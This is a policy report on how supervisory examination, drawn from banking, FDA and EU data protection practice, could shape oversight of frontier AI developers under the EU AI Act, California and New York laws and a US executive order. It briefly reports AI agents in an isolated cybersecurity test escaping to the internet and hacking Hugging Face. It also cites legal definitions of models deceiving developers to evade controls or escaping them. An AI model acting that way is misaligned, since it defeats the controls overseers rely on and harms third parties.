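# How supervisory examination would shape the oversight of frontier AI

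## What supervisory examination is and how it differs from statute

Supervisory examination is the planned review of a firm by government officials called examiners. They can see records that the public cannot, and they have discretion over how to act on them. Banks, medical device makers and nuclear plants all undergo it in some form. Legislatures tend to set general duties, such as operating safely or managing serious risk, and officials then work out what those duties require of each firm. Lawmakers have begun to place similar duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. What those duties require in practice will depend largely on who examines the companies and how.

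### Four layers of one duty

A duty to manage serious risk can reach a firm through a statute, a binding rule, non-binding guidance or supervisory examination. American banking has all four. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to forecast loan losses, and for two years nobody there has compared the forecasts with actual losses.

The statute, section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, allows regulators to order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", to fine it, or to end its deposit insurance. Congress did not define the phrase, so nobody could tell from the statute alone whether the bank with the unchecked model is in breach. A federal appeals court held in 1978 that Congress had meant to leave the phrase's "progressive definition" to the regulators. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) cites that ruling. The Office of the Comptroller of the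 Currency (OCC) issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). These two agencies and the Federal Reserve are the main federal supervisors of US banks.

That 2026 document is the binding rule, which took effect on November 2, according to law firm Orrick's note *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Under the rule, a practice is unsafe or unsound if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and, if continued, is likely to materially harm the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Material harm that has already happened also counts. To issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), the ordinary written finding that a bank must correct something, examiners need only show that such harm "could reasonably be expected". They can also issue an MRA for an actual violation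 of banking law.

This is far more definite than the statute, but someone still has to decide what is prudent and what is material. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin on the rule, explains that the threshold for material harm falls as the risk from a bank's size, complexity and activities rises. The same unchecked model could therefore lead to a finding at one bank but not at another.

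Guidance addresses the example most directly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC, describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as part of sound validation. It also states that the guidance is not enforceable and that the agencies will not criticize a bank for departing from it. A footnote adds that they may still act on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So the bank breaks no rule merely by skipping the comparison, but the omission can count against it if an examiner concludes that serious losses could follow.

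The examiner decides during the examination whether to draw that conclusion, based on how much lending depends on the model, how far off the forecasts might be and what other checks the bank has. The result may be an MRA, an informal "supervisory observation" that the bank is free to ignore, or nothing.

This last layer can change without a change in the statute. The Federal Reserve did not join the 2026 rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), an April memo to staff from the heads of its supervision division, limited safety-related findings to deficiencies that had caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm". The Federal Reserve issued a further update in September.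 Before the April memo, under an earlier version of the principles and with section 8 unchanged, its staff had already begun to review every open safety-related finding, and they closed or downgraded some that did not fit.

Commenters on the OCC and FDIC rule disagreed about how much to leave to examiners' judgment. One supporter complained that heavy use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking to private supervision of individual banks. Opponents argued that written rules had failed to keep up with banks' products before the 2008 financial crisis, and that a narrower standard would stop examiners from acting early. The agencies sided mostly with the supporters. The same disagreement is likely wherever a legislature writes a broad duty for an industry that changes quickly.

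### How supervision differs from investigation, licensing and lawsuits

Examinations are one tool of supervision. Peter Wills, who favors supervision for AI, defines it in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* as access to a firm's non-public information outside the normal process of investigation, together with discretion over when and how to intervene. Michael Bennett argues in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* that access and discretion go together. An official who may demand almost any document has to choose which ones to demand, and would have little leverage over a reluctant firm if they could do nothing with the answers.

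An examination can begin without the suspicion or accident that normally prompts an investigation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both at medical device factories. In *FDA’s Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, Karen Masley-Joseph (2026) distinguishes surveillance inspections, which can take place without any complaint, from for-cause inspections, which follow a signal, an issue or a complaint.

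Licensing requires an official decision before an activity begins. With few exceptions, the maker of a Class III medical device, the highest-risk class, may not sell it until the FDA has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. Approval does not ensure that the factory will keep building the device as designed. The FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the agency's manual for its own inspectors, treats the soundness of the design and of the manufacturing process as separate questions. Inspectors return to the factory after approval, which shows that a regime can combine licensing with supervision.

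In a private lawsuit, an injured person asks a court to rule on harm that has usually already happened. The parties can obtain each other's documents only once the case is under way. Wills doubts that liability can deal well with society-wide risks, such as the use of AI in weapons development. Supervisors can step in before anyone is hurt, but they work largely out of public view. Findings against US banks are confidential, so outsiders have few ways to check whether an examiner was too harsh or too lenient.

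### One examination from start to finish

The Federal Reserve divides a bank examination into six steps: scoping, a letter to the bank, the examination itself, an assessment, a written report and follow-up. Its *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022) adds deadlines for certain examinations of large banks.

The law requires some examinations, but officials mostly choose what to examine based on a bank's known and potential risks. For large banks, they draw up a plan each year. Preparation starts eight to twelve weeks before an examination, when the lead examiners draft a scope memo that sets out the banks to be covered, the goals and the work to be done. A steering group of senior staff debates the memo at least 50 days before the start and approves it at least 37 days before. Examiners need fresh approval to change the scope significantly, for example to look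 at a risk that the memo left out.

An entry letter is due to the bank at least 37 days before the examination starts. It gives the examination's purpose and dates, the documents examiners want and the people they want to meet. The bank typically sends the documents a week ahead. Examiners then read them, test the bank's processes and interview staff and managers. Bennett gives an example of a question bank supervisors ask in meetings: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

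Within seven days of the last day on site, each examiner writes a memo with conclusions and proposed findings. The examiner in charge may comment on that memo but may not edit it. A combined memo follows within 21 days, and colleagues then debate the proposed findings in one or more formal meetings. A separate record tracks how each finding changed and who disagreed. The bank sees none of these papers, but it gets a close-out meeting within 60 days of the on-site work and a letter with the remaining findings. The bank must correct any "matter requiring attention" (MRA), and must do so urgently if the finding is a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA).

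The bank's managers fix the weakness, and examiners judge whether the fix is good enough. But Guynn and Williams instruct Federal Reserve examiners to rely on the bank's internal auditors for that judgment when the auditors' work is sound. If the bank does not act, examiners can lower its confidential rating, or the Federal Reserve can begin an enforcement action and use the written finding as part of its case.

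### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities. By this they meant abilities that could severely harm public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception. They included models that only might have these capabilities so that safeguards would apply before anyone knew whether a given model had them. They conceded that their definition was too loose to serve as law.

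A capability evaluation tests for such abilities. For instance, testers might ask a model to find and exploit a flaw in software, and record how often it succeeds. Reviewing a developer's procedures is different work. As Bennett points out, supervisors usually start by assessing how well a firm manages its risks, and examine the underlying data only on important questions or when they doubt what the firm has told them. An examiner could find that a developer's procedures are sound and still not know what its newest model can do.

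The idea of examining these companies dates back to at least 2023. That year, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through a supervisory authority or licenses.

### Three older regimes

Most of the evidence on how examination works in practice comes from older fields, three of which are especially useful for frontier AI. Bank examiners have long had to judge whether a firm's own testing of its models is adequate. The FDA publishes its instructions to inspectors, which makes the inspectors' choices unusually visible. Data protection authorities already have power over AI developers, because those companies train models on personal data.

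In US banking, the OCC supervises national banks, the FDIC supervises state-chartered banks that are not members of the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Reserve supervises those that are, along with the holding companies that own banks. Federal statutes give all three the power to examine. Banks in satisfactory condition generally receive a rating every 12 to 18 months, and large banks go through several examinations a year. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* reports that at the end of 2025 the eight largest US banking groups had 121 open findings, about 15 each, and the 3,316 smallest organizations had 1,007, about one for every three organizations. Model risk management, a bank's system for checking that its models are sound and properly used, is one of many subjects examiners cover.

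FDA investigators inspect device makers under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which since 2017 has required the agency to schedule these inspections according to risk. If a factory's owner refuses or delays an inspection, the law treats the devices made there as adulterated, and the company may not sell them. The binding rule is the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect in its present form in February 2026 and incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485. Investigators also work from an inspection manual, but the FDA (2026) told manufacturers at a public session in April that the manual is an internal procedure, does not count as guidance and binds neither the agency nor the public.

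Each European Union member state has at least one data protection authority. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows the authority to audit how a company handles personal data, enter its premises and order it to hand over information. The GDPR sets no schedule for examining companies. The authorities must deal with complaints from the public, and they have a vast number of businesses to oversee, since almost every business holds personal data.

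None of these fields matches frontier AI closely. Bank regulators can express harm in money, and the FDA can count deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Harm to privacy is harder to measure, but privacy authorities have a detailed law to apply. For frontier AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described considerable uncertainty and disagreement even about how to identify and measure the risks. An examiner who considers a developer's safeguards inadequate has no accepted figure to cite.

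Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier, which is an advantage because each could have its own team of examiners, as the largest banks do. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight biggest banks. The drawback is that examiners would have very few other firms to compare each company with.

Speed is the hardest difference to plan around. A device maker has to revalidate a manufacturing process when it makes significant changes, so inspectors know when to look. Banks can collapse within days, as Silicon Valley Bank did in March 2023, but bank examiners know the usual causes. AI developers tend to concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, but Bennett expects the gravest risks to arise earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model in its own research. An examination that takes two or three months to prepare could begin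 after the model it was meant to cover is already in use. US bank regulators faced a milder form of this problem when they left generative AI and AI agents out of their 2026 guidance on models, saying both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

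## What frontier AI laws leave to the officials who apply them

Most frontier AI laws are new statutes, supplemented by few binding rules and little guidance. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. Illinois has also enacted one, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the think tank AEI. A US executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing. All of these leave important terms open to interpretation. They differ most in how far they let officials inspect what a company is doing internally.

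### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission decides.

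Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The article does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be, how much risk may remain after mitigation, or which attackers the security must withstand.

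Some of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, but they do not have to. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
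- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. It describes "state of the art" less exactly, as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, so the standard changes as research advances.

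Each company that signs the code sets its own limit on acceptable risk, justifies it in a safety framework, and sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office along with a report on each model. Staff there must judge whether the limit is reasonable, but the code gives them no figure to judge it by. A company that has not signed must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission decides what is adequate.

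The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance, without first suspecting a breach. It has sent its first requests.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Before evaluating a model to check compliance, it must conclude that the documents it has are insufficient. That condition does not apply when it evaluates a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

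Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also make a provider's promises binding. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

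Of the four instruments, the AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, because it gives officials both access and discretion. But Articles 91 to 93 set no regular cycle of examinations and do not provide for visits to a developer's offices or interviews with its staff. If the AI Office doubts a document, it may have to send another letter, while a bank examiner can usually question the person who wrote it.

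### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

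According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), SB-53 requires covered developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state attorney general enforces it through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

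The central term is "catastrophic risk". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California and New York define it identically and require identical frameworks. The New York law, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

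Applying the definition takes judgment despite its figures, because someone has to apply it before any harm occurs. Suppose a developer estimates a one in 1,000 chance that its model will help someone kill more than 50 people with a pathogen. The definition does not settle whether that risk is "material". It also does not clearly cover an attack that a hacker directs while the model does the technical work, because a human is then overseeing the model. Whether the state laws cover such an attack may depend on how much human direction counts as "meaningful". The EU code's category of offensive hacking does include this kind of help from a model.

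The law leaves still more to the developers, who write their own frameworks. Each large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks, and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must then follow its framework, but the law sets no minimum for the thresholds or the mitigations. Companies have a reason to write vague frameworks, because an official could more easily prove a breach of a precise one.

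SB 53 does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to examine developers. Its staff must work out from the reports they receive whether something is wrong. They also decide how closely to read the reports and when to ask for more. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

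### New York's RAISE Act

New York has assigned its frontier AI law to a regulator with long experience of examinations. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

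The law covers the same developers as California's if their models are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Large developers must publish a framework. Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to, they must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.

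Law firms have interpreted the act as granting considerable power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", and Alston & Bird wrote that the department now has "direct regulatory authority" over large AI developers. Because the department examines banks, it would be natural to expect it to examine AI developers too.

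The final text does not support that expectation. It authorizes the office to make rules, collect disclosure statements and incident reports, share reports with other agencies, charge developers for the cost of oversight and impose certain fines. No clause allows the office to inspect a developer, interview its staff, issue a subpoena or test a model. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the act does not set out how to verify them.

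The rulemaking power could narrow this gap. The act's section on rules, *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026), lets the office consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident or copies of developers' frameworks. Large developers must renew their disclosure statement at least every two years, and it must contain "all the information required by the office", a phrase officials could use to ask detailed questions. Each large developer must also name a contact for inquiries, although the act does not explicitly require the company to answer them.

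Written questions fall short of an examination. The office would probably need an amendment or a power from another statute to place staff inside a developer. It could try to create the power by rule, but a developer could reasonably object in court that the act covers only reporting and publication.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the act would have required a yearly audit by an independent third party and given state officials access to developers' unredacted safety protocols. The final text includes neither provision. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, and they must keep the full version for five years, but the act does not require them to show it to the office. In May 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the act's sponsors,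 introduced New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026), which would add third-party verification. The Senate referred it to committee.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to missing documents and reports, materially false statements and failure to follow the developer's own framework. The office itself can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act lists no penalty if they don't.

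Much will depend on how officials read the reports they get and what they treat as a reportable incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most were running on an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). If the same thing happened after the RAISE Act took effect, the company might not have to report it. Most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to elicit that behavior. Officials would have to decide whether the agents had deceived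 anyone and what the test was designed to elicit.

New York is only now hiring the people who will make these decisions. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office, called DIGIT, announced the hire in September. He is Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit that was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

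New York also plans to have a state research center test AI models independently, according to *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026). The tests could check companies' claims about released models. To test an unreleased model, the state would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power that the RAISE Act does not grant.

### The federal executive order

Under President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", the federal government asks developers for access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. This gives officials earlier access than the state laws do, but only if the developer agrees. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* quotes a disclaimer that the relevant section creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,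 or permitting requirement". A developer that declines breaks no rule and faces no penalty under the framework.

The order leaves officials to decide which models are covered. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities by August 1, in consultation with other officials, and to set the score above which a model is covered. The benchmark is classified and the NSA administers it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that is poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall outside the framework.

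Developers that take part also help the government choose "trusted partners", which get early access to covered models to make critical infrastructure more secure. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* points out that the order sets no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a powerful hacking tool is valuable, so officials would have some influence even over companies that have no legal duty to cooperate. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

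### Who decides what the open terms mean

The table lists the main terms that these instruments leave open. In the EU and the two states, the developer is usually the first to interpret them, while under the executive order officials are.

| Open term | Where it appears | What the text settles | Who fills in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State of the art" | AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluations must include adversarial testing | The developer chooses its methods; the AI Office judges them |
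| "Adequate" cybersecurity | AI Act, Article 55 | Protection must cover the model and its physical infrastructure | The developer sets a security goal; the AI Office judges it |
| "Systemic risk" | AI Act | A computing threshold; the code adds four named risks | The Commission designates models; developers look for further risks |
| "Catastrophic risk" | SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident | The developer estimates the risk; the attorney general can challenge it in court; New York's office can make rules |
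| "Adequacy of mitigations" | SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer must describe how it reviews adequacy before release or extensive internal use | Mainly the developer |
| "Covered frontier model" | Executive order | The test concerns advanced cyber capabilities | The NSA and other agencies, through a classified benchmark |
| "Trusted partners" | Executive order | Their access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure | Participating developers and federal officials |

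A court may ultimately decide what the terms in the state laws mean, but only if the attorney general sues. Until then, a developer can keep its own interpretation simply because nobody has challenged it. A bank is less likely to keep a convenient interpretation for long, because examiners return regularly and can tell it they disagree.

### Covering developers rather than models

Coverage under all of these instruments depends on a model's properties, though the two states add a revenue test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for basing coverage on the company instead. A law could, for instance, cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development.

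One of their reasons is that computing thresholds become outdated. Developers now get large improvements from techniques applied after a model's initial training, and from letting it reason for longer when it answers, so the size of a training run is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Another is that many risks come from how a company behaves as a whole. Weak security could let a thief take any of its models, and employees could misuse a model that the company never releases. A spending threshold would also exempt small companies that adapt a powerful model but lack the resources for a large compliance department.

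Bank examiners have authority over the bank, so they can ask about a particular loan without proving that it is dangerous. With similar authority over an AI developer, officials could look at an unfinished model or a change in security practices without first arguing about whether some model had crossed a threshold.

A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, because training a model of any given ability tends to get cheaper and the company could copy techniques that larger rivals paid to discover. The New York and California laws measure revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would not count as a "large" developer, however capable its models were. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by covering any company that meets either a spending test or a capability test, but officials would still have to measure capabilities.

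New York's law already partly regulates the company itself. A covered large developer's framework must address internal use, security and governance as well as model releases. The office still has to trust the company on most of this, because the law gives it no way to observe the company at work.

### Bills in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part before deploying their systems and supply information on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would require developers to give federal officials the access that is voluntary under the June order.

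In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill on shutdown controls. It would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a covered system, according to a release from Lieu's office that Spangler quotes. Officials would still need a way to find out whether the shutdown worked. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

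In a December 2025 executive order, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. If courts or Congress set aside the laws in California and New York, federal officials would have to rely largely on what developers agreed to show them.

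## How data protection authorities choose which AI risks to investigate

Examiners must first choose whom to examine, and Europe's data protection authorities have been making that choice about AI companies since early 2023, when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. Few other regulators have done so for as long. The GDPR leaves much of the choice to the data protection authorities, but it also requires them to take up matters that others bring to them.

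### What brings a company to an authority's attention

Article 57 of the GDPR requires authorities to deal with complaints only "to the extent appropriate". An authority can decide how much effort a complaint deserves, but it cannot ignore one. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish authority over a complaint about Meta from May 2018, the month the GDPR took effect, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

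Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) matters most for AI because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 percent more than in 2024. About a fifth of them became formal complaints. The most common subject, at 42 percent, was a request for a copy of one's own data, and most of those disputes had begun as a different conflict, such as a falling-out with an employer.

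Complaints tend to be about harms that somebody notices. A person whose employer withholds a file knows about it and can write to the authority, but hardly anyone outside an AI developer could complain that an unreleased model was good at designing pathogens.

AI is also increasing the number of complaints. The DPC noted that many people now use AI tools when they complain, which adds to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555, and linked the rise to the growing use of AI-based tools (Agence Europe, *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, 2026). Most were inadmissible, but staff still had to read them before rejecting them.

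Companies must report breaches of personal data, normally within 72 hours. The DPC received 6,521 such reports in 2025, and half of them involved correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. The duty to report falls on whoever held the data. If a hacker used an AI model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital would have to report the theft but might not know that the hacker had used a model.

News coverage can lead an authority to act quickly. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X over Grok, the social network's built-in chatbot. The commission had been questioning the company since the media reported a few weeks earlier that users could prompt Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children.

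Some companies approach a data protection authority before they launch a product. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), describes this kind of supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The DPC's own staff carry out this supervision, whereas US privacy regulators have often relied on private auditors. The DPC (2026) announced that between 2021 and 2025 its staff dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that most of these engagements ended in recommendations. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI now accounts for a quarter of the authority's contact with companies.

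### One lead authority for each company

Most large AI services operate across borders, and the GDPR assigns a cross-border case to a single lead authority, in the country where the company has its main European establishment. The other authorities can object to the lead's draft decision. If the lead rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit, issues a binding decision. In 2021 the board made Ireland's authority raise its fine on WhatsApp, to €225 million. Mondaq reports that the board issued no such decisions in 2024 or 2025 and interprets this as a sign of growing consensus.

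A company with no European establishment has no lead authority, so any European data protection authority can act against it. OpenAI was in that position on March 20, 2023, when a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, known as the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. It suspended the ban in April, ordered changes and kept investigating.

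In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It had concluded that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and did not tell people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also objected that OpenAI lacked age checks and had failed to report a data breach.

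By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, incorporated four days after the bug. The DPC recognized the subsidiary as the company's European establishment on February 15, 2024. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine because the Garante had not reached a final decision before that recognition and so had lost jurisdiction to Ireland. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

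As a result, the Irish authority, the DPC, decides whether anyone in the EU will pursue those questions. Several other authorities had already sent it their OpenAI files. In 2025 the DPC announced three new inquiries, into a children's hospital service, TikTok and X. PPC Land argues that the rule rewards companies for settling where the authority is busiest or slowest. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, but a company can change which authority sets the priorities by opening an office.

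### How few cases end in a fine or an order

The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million that year. It had 87 statutory inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border, and it issued ten final decisions during the year. Five of the ten ended in a fine, an order to change something, or both. Three ended in a reprimand alone, and in two the DPC found no infringement. The fines came to €531 million, all but €773,000 of it from TikTok, which has appealed. The DPC cannot collect any fine until a court confirms it, and it collected €125,000 in 2025.

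Most complaints against large companies end in a settlement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, and 163 of them were settled amicably. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had criticized a similar share, 83 percent, in earlier years, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*. The Council cited European Data Protection Board guidelines that advise against settling when a company offends repeatedly or the case affects many people. A settlement may satisfy the person who complained, but other users learn little from it about whether the practice is legal.

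The campaign group noyb calculated from EDPB statistics that 1.3 percent of cases across Europe ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023 (*Data Protection Day*, 2025). Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025, carried out 244 inspections and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. The EDPB counted 414 new cross-border cases that year, up from 350 in 2024, and €1.15 billion in fines, of which Ireland accounted for nearly half.

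These percentages make the authorities look more lenient than they are, because a "case" can be just a request for advice, as in Ireland. The number of formal decisions is more informative. An authority that completes ten a year cannot issue one for every new AI model, and it has good reason to focus on areas where it already has evidence of harm.

### Eight AI cases

The table covers eight of the main European actions on AI. Replika is an AI companion app, DeepSeek is a Chinese developer, and My AI is Snapchat's chatbot. The UK applies its own version of the GDPR.

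| Case | Trigger | Main legal provisions | Risk examined | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data breach | Legal basis, transparency, age checks, breach reporting (Articles 5, 6, 12, 13, 24, 25, 33) | Training on personal data; use by children; exposed chat titles | 10 days from breach to ban; 19 more months to the fine | €15 million fine, annulled in 2026 |
| Replika, Italy | Media reports and the authority's own tests | Legal basis, transparency, age checks (Articles 5, 6, 12, 13, 24, 25) | Harm to children and emotionally fragile users | 26 months from first order to fine | €5 million fine in 2025 |
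| My AI, UK | Product launch | Impact assessment (Article 35) | Whether Snap had assessed the risks to users, especially teenagers | 11 months | Snap redid its assessment; no penalty |
| Meta AI training, Ireland | Meta's plan to use public posts | Transparency, right to object, legal basis | Training on Facebook and Instagram posts | Pause in June 2024; review resumed in February 2025 | Changes to notices, objection form and filters; no formal approval |
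| DeepSeek, Italy | Surge in users and a consumer group's complaint | Legal basis, transparency | What data the chatbot collected and where it went | 2 days from first questions to block | Block on processing Italians' data |
| Grok training, Ireland | Authority's own initiative | Legal basis, purpose limitation, transparency | Training on public posts on X | Opened April 2025; still gathering information at year-end | No decision by the end of 2025 |
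| ChatGPT Agent, Ireland | OpenAI told the authority before launch | Impact assessment, transparency | An agent's access to users' accounts and data | 5 months | Clearer notices; product launched |
| Grok images, Ireland | Media reports | Legal basis, design, impact assessment (Articles 5, 6, 25, 35) | Sexualized images of real people, including children | Opened within weeks of the reports, in February 2026 | Formal inquiry |

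All eight cases concern personal data, as any case under a data protection law must. This requirement also affects which problems appear in the final decision. When the Garante first acted against Replika, in February 2023, it was worried that the app gave children unsuitable answers and could affect the moods of vulnerable people. The GDPR has no article on emotional dependence, and when the Garante fined the app's maker two years later, it relied on the lack of a valid legal basis, an inadequate privacy notice and missing age checks.

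The authorities moved fastest when a product was already famous. Italy's Garante blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, while the chatbot topped the app store charts, and it banned ChatGPT four months after its release. Its full investigations took far longer. It fined OpenAI 19 months after the ChatGPT ban, and a developer can replace its leading model several times in that period.

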